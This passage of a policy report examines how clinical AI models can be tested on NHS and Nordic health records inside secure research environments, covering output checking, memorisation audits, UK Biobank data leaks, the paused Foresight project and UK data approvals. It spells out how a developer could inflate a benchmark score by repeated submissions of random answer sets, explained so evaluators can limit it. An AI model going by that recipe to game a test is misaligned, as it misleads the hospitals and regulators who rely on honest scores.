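Many clinical products look things up in drug guides or search the web. A TRE cannot allow unrestricted searching, because a query such as "seizure in 54-year-old with diabetes taking metformin" would send patient details to the search company. The usual substitute is a fixed copy of the reference material inside the TRE. Li and colleagues split four exercise guidelines into 289 passages and built a database of precautions from US drug labels. Their system could search both without going online.

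Such tools can have a large effect on performance. Among 300 participants with cancer, the automated judge rated 99% of plans as meeting all the safety limits, compared with 82% when the system ran without the guidelines. (Clinicians rated the full system's safety less favourably, with an average score of 81 out of 100 across the 80 plans they reviewed.) An evaluator who removes a product's reference material to satisfy a TRE's rules may therefore make the product look much worse than it is. But if the product normally searches the live web, a fixed copy could make it look better than it is by excluding unreliable pages.

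### What a test might cost

Computing costs depend heavily on how long the machines stay switched on. At an invented price of £3 an hour per H100 processor, renting two continuously for the five months of the Cheshire and Merseyside project would cost about £22,000, while renting them for only 200 hours would cost £1,200. Lehväslaiho and colleagues therefore want operators to offer a cheaper "hibernation" state for projects that are waiting for something, such as a corrected container or a clinician's marks.

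Staff time could easily cost more. In London, preparing and checking each company's software took an average of more than seven months. Manual steps also raise the operator's costs, and Lehväslaiho and colleagues warn that they make a basic SPE expensive to run, even though it is quick to set up. Unlike a purpose-built environment, a national one could spread the cost of automation over many tests.

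### Which results can leave

Output checking is easiest for summary scores. If a model detected 4,500 of 5,000 cases, releasing those two numbers reveals nothing about any particular patient. Small groups need more care because a percentage can reveal a count that the checker has hidden. If a table omits the number of missed cases but shows that the model detected 86% of 50, a reader can work out that it missed 7.

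The published tables from the All of Us study show how easily a hidden count can be worked out. They give small counts only as "<20", including the number of people in the cancer sample who gave their sex as "other" or did not answer. But the same table lists 193 women and 103 men in a sample of 300, which leaves 4. The harm is slight, since the category mixes several kinds of answer. A checker could have prevented the calculation by rounding one of the other counts.

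Graphs can also disclose information about individual patients. An ROC curve, which is used to calculate the AUROC, moves in steps, and in a small group each step may represent one patient. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping the scores into bands before drawing the curve.

Free-text answers take much longer to check because a language model may mention a rare disease, an unusual job or an exact date anywhere in its answer. Li and colleagues' systems produced 3,300 exercise plans. Reading each for two minutes would take a checker 110 hours, and a tired checker could still miss something. It is more sensible to score the answers inside the TRE and release only the scores.

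Example cases are the most useful part of an evaluation for a clinician and among the hardest to release. Normand and colleagues published 45, many with the patient's exact age, diagnoses and drug doses. Each describes one person, so rules about minimum counts cannot determine whether it is safe to publish. A checker has to judge whether anyone could recognise the patient, and can ask for an age band or remove details that do not affect the point. Li and colleagues instead illustrated their system with two simulated cases, which protect participants but cannot show readers a mistake the system made on a real record.

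Error messages also count as outputs, because the log a developer wants to see after a crash may contain part of the record that caused it. The London team avoided much of this problem by giving companies a separate set of sample images to test their software on. Without such a sample, every failed run could require another output check. Findata, Finland's health data authority, allows up to five working days for each check, so ten checks could add ten weeks.

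Lehväslaiho and colleagues write that checking ranges from straightforward for totals from large registers to "outright impossible" for complex mixtures of data. They suggest training researchers, giving them automated feedback and storing a copy of everything that leaves, so that staff can investigate suspected problems later. A stored copy would help establish who made a mistake, but it could not undo a disclosure. The EHDS also requires the health data access body to review what users ask to download, so later investigation cannot replace checking beforehand.

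### Checking trained models with SACRO-ML

If a model learns from records inside a TRE, its weights may carry information about patients. Recalibrating a risk score produces only one or two new numbers, which are easy to clear for release, but retraining a language model can change billions of weights, too many for anyone to check by reading.

SACRO-ML is a set of tools that simulate attacks on models trained on sensitive data to check whether the models are safe to release. In a membership inference attack, the tester takes some people whose records were in the training data and an equal number whose records were not, and uses the model's responses to try to tell them apart. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the attack is right 90% of the time, the model reveals who was in the data. That could disclose a diagnosis if, for example, everyone in the training data had dementia.

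DARE UK, a programme to improve the UK's TREs, describes a trial of SACRO-ML in the East of England's regional secure data environment. The trial is part of VISTA, a project that began in March 2025 and is led by Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust. The team has tried SACRO-ML on sample models and is developing a risk assessment policy for training AI on the environment's records. It is also testing SACRO, a related set of tools that helps staff check ordinary research results.

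These tools address a different problem from the one an imported model creates. A company's finished model was not trained on the TRE's records, and if its weights stay fixed during the test, they will contain no information from those records. The operator can delete the model afterwards instead of checking it for release. The risks lie in what the software does while it runs, what it writes to disk and what its answers contain.

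*Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* by Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) comes closer to covering imported models. They developed a risk assessment for AI models at Dementias Platform UK, whose Data Portal gives researchers secure access to data for dementia research. Like VISTA, they were mainly concerned with models that leave the environment, but they also built a secure way to host models and connect separate datasets, so researchers can validate a model externally without exposing the records. They report favourable early feedback from the people involved. This is some evidence that the approach is acceptable, but not that it would satisfy a company with a secret model.

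The TEHDAS2 specification would treat an imported model much like any other software. Lehväslaiho and colleagues report that SPE operators are drafting a common procedure for checking files that users want to import, so that the operators can share the work. If the procedure covered AI models, one operator could check a company's container and others could accept the result, so the company would not need a separate security review in every country.

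## Can the test records stay unseen by the models they test?

Contamination occurs when test records, or information derived from them, influence the model under test. A contaminated model may score well because it was already exposed to the patients' records or the answers, and it will then do worse on a hospital's new patients. This risk is much lower for records in a trusted research environment (TRE) than for a public test. But a model may still have learned from the same patients in another dataset, from a leaked copy of the test records, or from its developer's earlier attempts at the test.

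### Why locked records are safer than public ones

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a medical exam and its answers are online, a model may have learned them during training without anyone intending to cheat, and the company may not know it happened.

Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they download MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records from Boston, and they may not pass it on. But every download creates another copy outside the custodian's control, and many researchers have built models on these records. A developer who starts from someone else's model may not know that it was trained on MIMIC-IV.

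A developer cannot download records that exist only inside a TRE. In the London eye-screening test, for example, the companies saw only sample images from patients who were not in the test. But outsiders also cannot check such a test for mistakes, as they could if its records were public.

### Models trained on the same patients

A company may lawfully train a model on a country's records and later submit it for a test on the same people. This would be a serious problem for testing Foresight in England, because its developers trained it on the records of about 57 million people, and almost any English test patient could be among them.

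If only some test patients were in the training data, a simple formula gives the effect:

Inflation of the score = share of test patients in the training data × (accuracy on those patients − accuracy on the others)

UK Biobank has about 500,000 volunteers, equal to less than 1% of England's population. Suppose a model trained on their records gives the right answer for every volunteer and for 80% of other people. It would score less than 80.2% on a random sample of England's population, but 100% on UK Biobank itself.

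The two collections will soon overlap more. In February 2026 the government approved access to coded GP records for UK Biobank researchers, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). A volunteer's GP history could then appear in both UK Biobank and a national NHS test. UK Biobank says it will not release the new records until it has stronger security, including output checking.

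UK Biobank gives each approved project its own participant codes, and NHS England does the same for each agreement, so an evaluator could not find the patients who appear in both datasets by comparing codes. The two organisations would have to match people by NHS number and mark the UK Biobank volunteers before the evaluator received the records.

Training on other patients' records from the same country does not contaminate the test. A model that has learned how English GPs code asthma has a real advantage in England, and a test there should reflect it. However, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in Estonia.

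### How UK Biobank data got out

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download pseudonymised data to their own computers. In August 2024 it moved most research to an online platform. By then it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, according to the June 2026 report of an oversight committee set up by UK Biobank (2026). About 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies.

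Some researchers published participants' data by accident. Journals often ask authors to share their analysis code, and researchers uploaded the data along with the code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained hospital diagnoses for over 400,000 participants.

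A Guardian reporter used a volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find the volunteer's diagnoses in the UK Biobank files, with the volunteer's help, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. UK Biobank stresses that the files contained no names or addresses.

Exposure on GitHub poses a greater contamination risk than a private leak, because companies commonly train language models on public code. There is no public evidence that any model learned from these files, but only the developers could check.

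In April 2026, an anonymous email told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers download their results, and nobody checked what the results contained. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported them as results. In two of the three cases, the hospitals said that someone outside the project had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify these claims. Before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had remarked that the platform seemed to have no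 output checking.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. Its chief executive told participants that it would strictly limit the size of files leaving the platform, according to the German broadcaster DW. Such a limit makes it harder to copy the whole collection but does not protect a test, because the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions fit in about 1.3 kilobytes.

The oversight committee wanted full output checking. Manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is also buying an automated system. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* announced a phased reopening from September 2026, at first without any downloads of results. In mid-November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

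### What the leaks imply for NHS records

These events do not show that records have leaked from NHS England's secure data environment (SDE). Staff there check every output, the control UK Biobank lacked. UK Biobank's leaks also resulted partly from 12 years of permitted downloads.

UK Biobank data that have been on the public internet include hospital diagnoses from NHS records, so parts of the NHS histories of several hundred thousand people have been exposed. Custodians of national data also used to send extracts to researchers, and may find it as hard as UK Biobank does to trace every copy. Recent records are therefore safer to use in a test than old ones.

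The listings also show that checking who has an account is not enough. Two-factor authentication stops a stranger with a stolen password, but it does not stop a researcher from letting a colleague use an open session. Output checking still works in that case because it does not depend on who is using the session.

Project-specific codes helped UK Biobank trace the data, because staff could match the codes in a seller's screenshot to one research project. However, the screenshot in the second listing pointed to one hospital's project, while the dataset the hospital later obtained from the seller had gone to a different project. UK Biobank then turned to its platform's access logs, which went back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

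Good access logs would let an evaluator check whether a developer had already worked with the test patients' records, and drop those patients from the test. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* argues that nobody can tell which datasets Foresight's team used, because projects in its environment could reach more data than they needed. This is a campaign group's claim, and the group also says NHS England could investigate. Detailed logs cost money to store and review, and even a complete log would not show that a user had photographed the screen.

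### Prompts that a developer keeps

When evaluators use a commercial model in the cloud, a contract may be all that stops the developer from keeping the prompts. Keeping them does not affect the current test, but it can spoil later ones.

Suppose a team gives a model patients' histories up to the end of 2024 and asks which of them had a stroke in 2025. A year later, another team tests the model on the same patients with histories up to the end of 2025. The new prompts contain the answers to the first test. If the developer trains its next model on them, nobody can use the first test again.

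Prompts for an AI judge are even riskier, because they often include the correct answer. A hospital that already uses the product may also send it the test patients' records during ordinary care. If a developer might keep prompts, evaluators should use each case only once, which is expensive when clinicians have to mark the answers.

### How repeated attempts inflate a score

A developer can tune a model to a test without seeing any records, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Even without deliberate tuning, picking the best of many attempts makes a model look better than it is.

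When a model with a true accuracy of 80% is tested on 10,000 independent cases, chance typically moves its score by 0.4 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000)). If a developer submits 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best score will be on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 81%. The expected score of that version on fresh records is still 80%.

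The table shows how much luck adds to the best score, in percentage points, if every version has a true accuracy of 80%.

| Cases in the test | Standard error | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

A large national test therefore protects the overall score well, but repeated attempts can still easily inflate scores for small ethnic groups or rare diseases. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same difficult patients, which reduces this inflation. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from 100 attempts is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

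Deliberate tuning can do much more damage. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". A developer submits 100 sets of random answers and notes which sets score below 50%. It reverses every answer in those sets, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100. The combined answers will score about 53% on this test, although they are based on no medical knowledge. With 1,000 sets, they would score about 60%. The developer would never need to see the records, because the submitted program could generate its random answers from each record by a fixed rule.

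Evaluators can limit this in several ways:

- **Fewer submissions.** The evaluator might allow one scored run per version, and count runs by partner companies together. Developers still need to fix faults, so they should have a separate practice set, as in the London test.
- **Coarse scores.** If the evaluator rounds to the nearest whole percentage point, about two-thirds of the random sets above will get the same score of 50%. But rounding also hides small real differences between products, and a simple pass or fail hides more.
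- **Refreshed test sets.** New cases remove the benefit of earlier tuning. They also make scores from different years hard to compare, unless the evaluator can still run the older models on the new cases.

Detailed results for each patient group help hospitals but also give developers more information for tuning their models to the test. An evaluator could keep these results private until a round of testing ends, then publish them in full and retire the cases. Replacing the cases would be fairly cheap for eye screening, where staff grade the images anyway, but expensive for medication reviews.

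### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation is hard to detect in health records because illness is partly predictable. If a model correctly continues a diabetic patient's record with a prescription for metformin, it may have memorised that patient's record or may have learned that many people with diabetes take metformin. Researchers therefore compare the model's performance on patients in its training data with its performance on similar patients who were not in it.

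In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested a small model built like GPT-2 for memorisation. They trained it on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV and held out about 57,000 others. Each record was a sequence of tokens representing parts of diagnosis codes, drugs, test results and the time between events. They ran three tests at an early, middle and late stage of training.

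In the first test, the model saw part of a patient's record and had to reproduce the next 100 tokens. The test used 3,000 patients from the training data and 3,000 others. More context improved the results for both groups. At the later stages, and with long contexts, the model did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on the training patients than on the others.

The second test tried to extract a sensitive diagnosis. For 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all with depression, the model received just enough of the record to distinguish that person from everyone in the training data, with no mention of depression. It then generated 20 continuations for each patient. At the middle stage, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, which showed no sign of memorisation. It also appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients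 who had never had the diagnosis. The short prompts made the test fairer, but they also gave the model little information that could trigger recall of a memorised record.

The third test used canaries, which are random labels that researchers plant in the training data. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after randomly adding an A or a B to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict such a label, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorized something about the patient.

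| | AUROC for training patients | AUROC for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Main model, middle stage | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Main model, late in training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Model trained on only 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The main model scored 0.549, slightly better than guessing, so it had memorised something but was confident about few individual patients. To check the method, the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients (last row), and the test detected that it had memorised almost every label.

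These results are reassuring for a small model trained on many patients, but less so for a large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred patients from one clinic, which is closer to the overtrained model. UK Biobank's oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt trained models to reproduce participants' records, and asked for an urgent review of the risk.

An evaluator cannot use canaries on a company's finished model, because someone has to plant them before training. The first two tests work on finished models, but the evaluator must know which patients were in the training data. A realistic answer does not by itself prove that the model trained on a patient's record. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can produce nearly word-for-word copies of text they never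 trained on. The paper recommends that researchers compare suspicious outputs with the training data, which for a commercial model requires the company's cooperation.

### Keeping some people out of all training

A national authority could reserve a random group of people for testing and keep their records out of every training project. Estonia already has a suitable way to choose them, the fixed rule used to select people for EST-Health-30 from their scrambled personal codes. Applying the same rule to every dataset would select the same people, even if the custodians never exchanged a list of names.

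The size of the group is a difficult choice because developers lose every reserved record for training. Reserving 2% of people in England would leave more than a million for testing, which is plenty for common diseases. But on the assumptions used earlier, a year of national eye screening would include only around 1,000 cases of proliferative retinopathy among Black patients, and a 2% group would contain about 20 of them. Getting 300 cases from a single year would mean reserving 30% of people.

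Every custodian would have to apply the rule, including research collections such as UK Biobank. It would come too late for data extracts that have already left the custodians, and for models that have already trained on almost everyone. The only people new to those models are babies, recent immigrants and others missing from the original data, who are not typical patients.

### Why a later date does not make known patients new

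Evaluators can instead use records dated after the model's training ended. A model trained on data up to December 2024 cannot have seen a heart attack that happened in 2026. Evaluators have to know the true cut-off date, including for any later fine-tuning, and wait for the outcomes. Testing one-year predictions takes at least a year, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

Even then, the model may have trained on earlier records of the same patients. For example, a woman may have received the same ten repeat prescriptions since 2022. If the training data included her record and a pharmacist's review of it, the model may reproduce the right advice when tested on her 2026 record, because little has changed. Long-term illnesses cause a similar problem. A hospital may first record her kidney disease in 2026, although her GP recorded it in 2023. If the model trained on the GP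 record but the test uses only hospital data, the evaluator will mistake recall of the diagnosis for a successful prediction.

Combining a reserved group with later records separates these effects. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Records from before the cut-off | Records from after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 88% | 82% |
| People kept out of training | 82% | 80% |

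The authority chose the reserved people at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance. The 6-point gap in the older records therefore comes from training the model on one group and not the other. A 2-point gap remains in the newer records, although none of those outcomes could have been in the training data. Among the reserved people, the fall from 82% to 80% reflects changes over time, such as new treatments or coding rules. The 80% score is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know how the model will perform on patients who were not in its training data.

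## Who can permit an evaluation in the UK?

No single body can approve a test of clinical AI on records from the whole UK. Each collection of records has its own controller and application process, and some patients have opted out. A project may also be paused after it is approved. In June 2025 NHS England paused Foresight, an AI project that used the records of about 57 million people, after GPs' leaders said they had not known about it. The government has since set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) to simplify access, but it was still incomplete in December 2026.

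### Who controls the records

Under UK data protection law, a data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. GP practices and hospitals are the controllers of their own patients' records. NHS England is the controller of the national copies that it collects under instructions from ministers. An evaluator therefore applies to whichever body controls the copy of the records needed for the test.

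| Records | Who decides | Could an evaluator test a company's model? |
|---|---|---|
| One GP practice's records | The practice | Yes, if the practice agrees, but only on its own patients |
| NHS England's secure data environment (SDE) | NHS England | Yes, if the test would benefit health or care and is not purely commercial |
| Regional environments in England | Local committees acting for hospitals and GP practices | Yes in Cheshire and Merseyside, but each region decides for itself |
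| OpenSAFELY | NHS England | Possibly, for a risk score whose code can be public |
| SAIL Databank in Wales | SAIL, after an independent panel has reviewed the proposal | In principle, as research that benefits the public |
| Safe havens in Scotland (the Scottish name for TREs) | A national Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for national data, and local bodies for regional data | In principle, if the benefit to the public justifies the risk to privacy |

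The law lets NHS England share data only to support health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. A test that helps hospitals choose between products should qualify, but a test run only to give a company figures for its advertising should not.

The best precedent is a regional one from Cheshire and Merseyside, where a local data access group let Normand and colleagues test OpenAI's model on patients' records. But the model was open-weight, so the group never had to negotiate with OpenAI over secret software or access to the results. The London eye-screening team did negotiate with companies, in an environment built for that purpose.

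England has 11 regional SDEs, and their rules may become more alike. HDRS has paid the South West SDE to assess what it would need to adopt OpenSAFELY's tools (Allen, 2026, *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects*). The same SDE is drafting rules under which regional environments could apply to use the UK's national AI computers. If that succeeds, a region without powerful processors of its own could test large language models.

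### How long approval takes and what it costs

Researchers can spend months getting approval for hospital data and more months linking it to GP records and prescriptions, according to NHS England's *Health Data Research Service*. Melanie Ivarsson, the service's chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 that she had heard of researchers who took one or even two maternity leaves and returned to find their data still unavailable (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026).

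Such delays do more harm to an AI evaluation than to most medical research, because the company may replace its model in the meantime. Evaluators could ask for approval to test a type of model and specify the exact version later. The custodian would have to agree in advance which changes need a new review.

Like NHS England, HDRS will have to charge enough to cover the full cost of its services. Ivarsson told the committee that HDRS might charge different kinds of customers different prices, as Genomics England, the government's genome research company, already does. One committee member complained that access is very expensive even for the NHS's own researchers.

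### Plans to give ministers more control

Control of patient records in England may soon shift towards central government. The Health Bill would move NHS England's data functions to the health secretary, according to the government's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026). The bill would also create a single patient record that combines information from GPs, hospitals and other services.

GPs would still control the records in their own systems, but the Department of Health and Social Care would probably become a controller of the copies in the single patient record, according to Pulse's *DHSC set to become data controller for GP data*. The department told Pulse that practices would not be liable if someone later passed those copies to researchers. Evaluators would find one controller much easier to deal with than about 6,000 practices.

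The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, wants GPs to remain controllers of the GP record so that they can speak up for patients when others want to use it. medConfidential fears that government control would give politicians more influence over the use of medical records, according to Digital Health News' *BMA calls for GPs to control single patient record data*. HDRS has not settled who should be the controller for research. Ivarsson told the Lords that her team was still working this out.

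### Research, service evaluation and regulatory testing

The approvals also depend on why someone is running the test. Three organisations might run the same heart failure model on the same hospital's records:

- **A university** wants to know whether the model works equally well in every ethnic group, and plans to publish the answer. This is research, because it aims to produce knowledge that others can use.
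- **The hospital** already uses the model and wants to know how many patients it missed last year. This is service evaluation, which judges care that an organisation currently provides.
- **The manufacturer** wants evidence that its product meets the legal requirements for sale. This is regulatory testing, although the study may also count as research.

Most pre-deployment evaluations are research, because a hospital cannot evaluate a service it has not started to provide. Calling such a test a service evaluation might avoid some paperwork, but people could then complain that nobody had properly reviewed the project.

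Data protection law has separate conditions for using health data for research, for managing health services, and for keeping medical devices safe. Service evaluation does not need approval from a research ethics committee. Research on existing records usually does not need it either if the researchers cannot identify the patients, though a data custodian may still ask for an ethical review. A manufacturer faces extra rules if its test affects patients' care, but a test on stored records does not affect care.

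Evaluators must also respect the duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. If they need identifiable records and cannot ask every patient for consent, they can apply for an exemption under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which covers England and Wales. The Health Research Authority decides applications for research, and the health secretary decides the others. Evaluators can often avoid applying by asking the custodian to link the records and remove the identifiers before granting access.

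### How the opt-outs apply

England's two opt-outs apply at different points. Records covered by the GP-level opt-out stay in the practice, so they should never reach a TRE. The national data opt-out covers confidential patient information, which is information that identifies someone and reveals something about their health or care. It does not cover anonymous data or studies that the patient has specifically agreed to join.

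For example, a woman with diabetes has opted out nationally, and a university asks her hospital for eye photographs. The hospital must leave hers out if it would send them with her NHS number, but it can include them if it removes everything that could identify her.

Pseudonymised records in a TRE fall between these two cases. A custodian can argue that the records are effectively anonymous to researchers who see only codes and cannot take the data away. medConfidential replies that such records are still personal data, and claims that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, agrees. Both positions can be right, because data protection law and the opt-out use different tests. But patients who have opted out of research may not accept that their records can be used once their names are removed.

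*HDRS could be good* (medConfidential, 2026) urges HDRS to leave out everyone who has opted out of research, though medConfidential expects the health department, not HDRS, to decide. An evaluator could leave these people out even if the rules allow their inclusion, since doing so would usually change a national score very little.

The national opt-out rate rose from below 1% to above 5% in 2021, when the government planned to collect GP records for research and planning. Later increases have been much smaller. About 20,000 people opted out in 2023 when the NHS announced its Federated Data Platform, which uses software from the American company Palantir. Stanciuc reports that about 60,000 people, or about 0.1% of England's population, opted out over four months in 2026. In a letter to MPs that August, the minister for health innovation blamed media interest for the opt-outs and said that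 mistrust of Palantir could make patients less willing to share their data.

A patient who is angry about Palantir's platform may opt out of both the platform and a largely unrelated test of an eye-screening model, so evaluators depend on public trust in projects they do not run.

### What happened to Foresight

Researchers trained Foresight inside the national NHS England SDE to predict what would happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They described the training data as routinely collected and de-identified, and gave hospital admissions and COVID-19 vaccinations as examples. They wanted to predict health outcomes for groups of patients across England.

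According to medConfidential, the project began in 2023 and the team announced it in a press release in 2025. A joint GP computing committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) then objected. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that GPs had supplied the data for COVID-19 research and did not know it was being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO.

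NHS England agreed to pause the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that NHS England defended how the project had been run. A group representing the GP profession had reviewed the data sharing agreement that covered the work. Only approved researchers had used the data, and staff would check results before any left the SDE.

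RCGP (2025) argued that GP practices, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". Securing the computers and approving the users does not guarantee this, because the data could have been safe inside the secure data environment (SDE) and still have been used for a purpose that GPs had not accepted.

Another possibility is that one group of GPs reviewed the agreement while another knew nothing about Foresight. NHS England had made the agreement with a group of researchers assembled by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, and if the agreement was broad, it might not have mentioned an AI model. medConfidential (2025) made a similar point in a complaint to the ICO. It had found one line in the 2020 public register of data uses, three years before the project began, and said that the line did not describe Foresight. It also said that NHS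 England had been unable to show that it had met its own obligations when it decided to allow the work.

### No published results and no published review

In September 2025 the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, but withheld part of the information (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). A year later the outcome of the review was still not public, as far as medConfidential could tell.

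A preprint about Foresight appeared in August 2026. medConfidential says in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the preprint contains no outputs from the SDE, because the team had not asked staff to check any before NHS England paused the project. medConfidential also says that NHS England paused it for breaking the rules, but the only reason NHS England gave in 2025 was that it wanted a review.

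medConfidential wants to know how the team could have claimed success in 2025 if no results had left the SDE. It sees three possible answers: the team has checked results that it should now publish, it had no basis for its claims, or it ignored the rules on outputs. The team may also have been describing what it hoped the model would do. Whichever is true, outsiders have no figures with which to judge Foresight. The missing results are not evidence that the model performed badly, because a paused project would have had trouble releasing good results too.

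An evaluator can learn from this dispute without knowing who was right. The application and the public register should say plainly that the project will test an AI model, name the company, and list the records it will use. The evaluator should tell GPs' representatives before the test starts and agree with the custodian what happens to the results if someone later stops the project. Without that agreement, a pause could prevent the evaluator from reporting that a model is dangerous.

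### Can a model be tested without its weights leaving?

medConfidential does not oppose all use of AI on health records. It argues that researchers can do the "abstract testing" needed for clinical safety inside a TRE, and then release what they have learned instead of the model. Large models may contain patients' data in a form that nobody can check, so the group does not want their weights to leave.

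The technical part of this argument is sound. In London, eight companies' systems ran inside the environment and only their answers left it. The Foresight team could in principle have asked to release a table showing how often the model's predictions were right. Such a table is far easier to check than billions of weights.

However, clinical safety also depends on how clinicians respond to a model, which a test on stored records cannot show.

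medConfidential's main example is also a poor match for AI. It points to RECOVERY, a trial that found that the steroid dexamethasone helped some patients with severe COVID-19. Doctors could act on that result as soon as they read it. Reading that a model predicts strokes well does not let a doctor predict anyone's stroke. A hospital has to run the model, so either the weights must leave the TRE or the hospital must send its patients' records in.

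This is a serious problem for a model trained inside a TRE, but it hardly affects a company's finished product. The copy in the TRE never needs to leave, because the company already has the weights and can supply them to hospitals directly. medConfidential's argument therefore works better for independent evaluation than for the kind of project it was criticising.

### Does testing raise the same objections as training?

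Testing an outside model avoids some of the objections to Foresight but not the main one. If GPs supplied records for COVID-19 research, testing a company's stroke model on them is as far outside that purpose as training a new model. An evaluator would need data whose agreed uses include such a test.

Testing a model poses less risk to privacy than training one, because a model with fixed weights retains nothing from the records, but only if the software and its prompts stay within the TRE. If evaluators send prompts to a company that keeps them, the test could expose more data than training inside a TRE would.

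Testing a model also requires fewer people's records than training one. Foresight was trained on records from almost everyone in England, while the London test used about 200,000 screening visits and the Cheshire and Merseyside clinician marked answers for 277 patients. Opt-outs are also easier to honour in testing. If a patient opts out, the evaluator can exclude their records from the next test, whereas removing their influence from a trained model may require retraining it.

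Commercial benefit could be a bigger objection to testing. A good score on national NHS records would help a company sell its product, and patients might feel that the NHS had given away something valuable. Ivarsson told the Lords that the public is largely comfortable with commercial use if it serves the public good and returns some value to the health system. A test would have a stronger claim to meet those conditions if bad scores were published too than if the company could keep the results private.

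### What the Health Data Research Service can offer

HDRS is a government-owned company that aims to give researchers one place to apply for health data from across the UK. It has up to £600 million over five years, with £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity. It plans to support itself from about 2030. In its first year, about half of its money goes on maintaining existing systems, including the national and regional SDEs.

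Ivarsson, who had led the clinical trials of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, became chief executive in early 2026. The chair is Baroness Blackwood, a former chair of the Commons science committee. She told the Lords that she was also on the board of the drug company BioNTech and would step down as chair of Genomics England at the end of 2026, partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

The government said in *Healthcare innovator appointed to Health Data Research Service* (2026) that HDRS would be operational in December 2026. A minister repeated that commitment in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Data Research Service* (2026). In July, BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported that the service had launched. BioCentury probably meant the company, because Blackwood had told the Lords a month earlier that the access point did not exist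 yet, and on 6 December HDRS said it was still being built.

By then, HDRS had started to fund other people's work. It is supporting 43 technology projects, and in December it announced £7.2 million for 11 research projects. According to HDRS, one of these, led by University College London, will link 750,000 NHS heart scans to patients' wider records. The project is about heart disease, but a collection like this could later help evaluators test AI that reads heart scans.

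Published descriptions of HDRS do not list AI evaluation among its main tasks. NHS England set out six planned capabilities, including linked records, diagnostic images and faster clinical trials, and the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) lists six similar goals. But Blackwood told the Lords that HDRS would enable the "development and validation of AI", and mentioned clinical safety and regulatory approval. Validation could easily include independent tests, but neither she nor Ivarsson said whether a company could submit a finished model, who would run the test, or whether anyone would publish the score.

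Ivarsson said HDRS will allow AI training only inside closed TREs, with all activity recorded and every output reviewed. She compared the service to a reading library, where people use the books on site, rather than a lending library. An imported model would fit that approach because it is brought to the records and only the results need to leave. HDRS also hopes to automate some output checking, which would help evaluators who need to release detailed scores for many patient groups.

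Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute separate from the similarly named HDRS, has committed itself more openly to AI evaluation. It says it will support "trustworthy AI development and evaluation" through secure, connected systems. In its strategy, however, HDR UK treats AI mainly as a method of scientific research and emphasises good training data more than testing products that hospitals might buy. HDR UK could help organise an independent test, but the evaluators would still need permission from whoever controls the records.

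## What do EU law, the Nordic countries and Estonia permit?

From 26 March 2029, the European Health Data Space (EHDS) will let evaluators apply for health records to test clinical AI. This EU law will apply directly in Finland, Denmark, Sweden and Estonia. Norway is outside the EU but is preparing to adopt the same rules. Until the EHDS rules apply, each country grants access under its own law. Researchers have already run models from abroad on national records in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, but they had built most of these models themselves.

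### Tests that the EHDS permits

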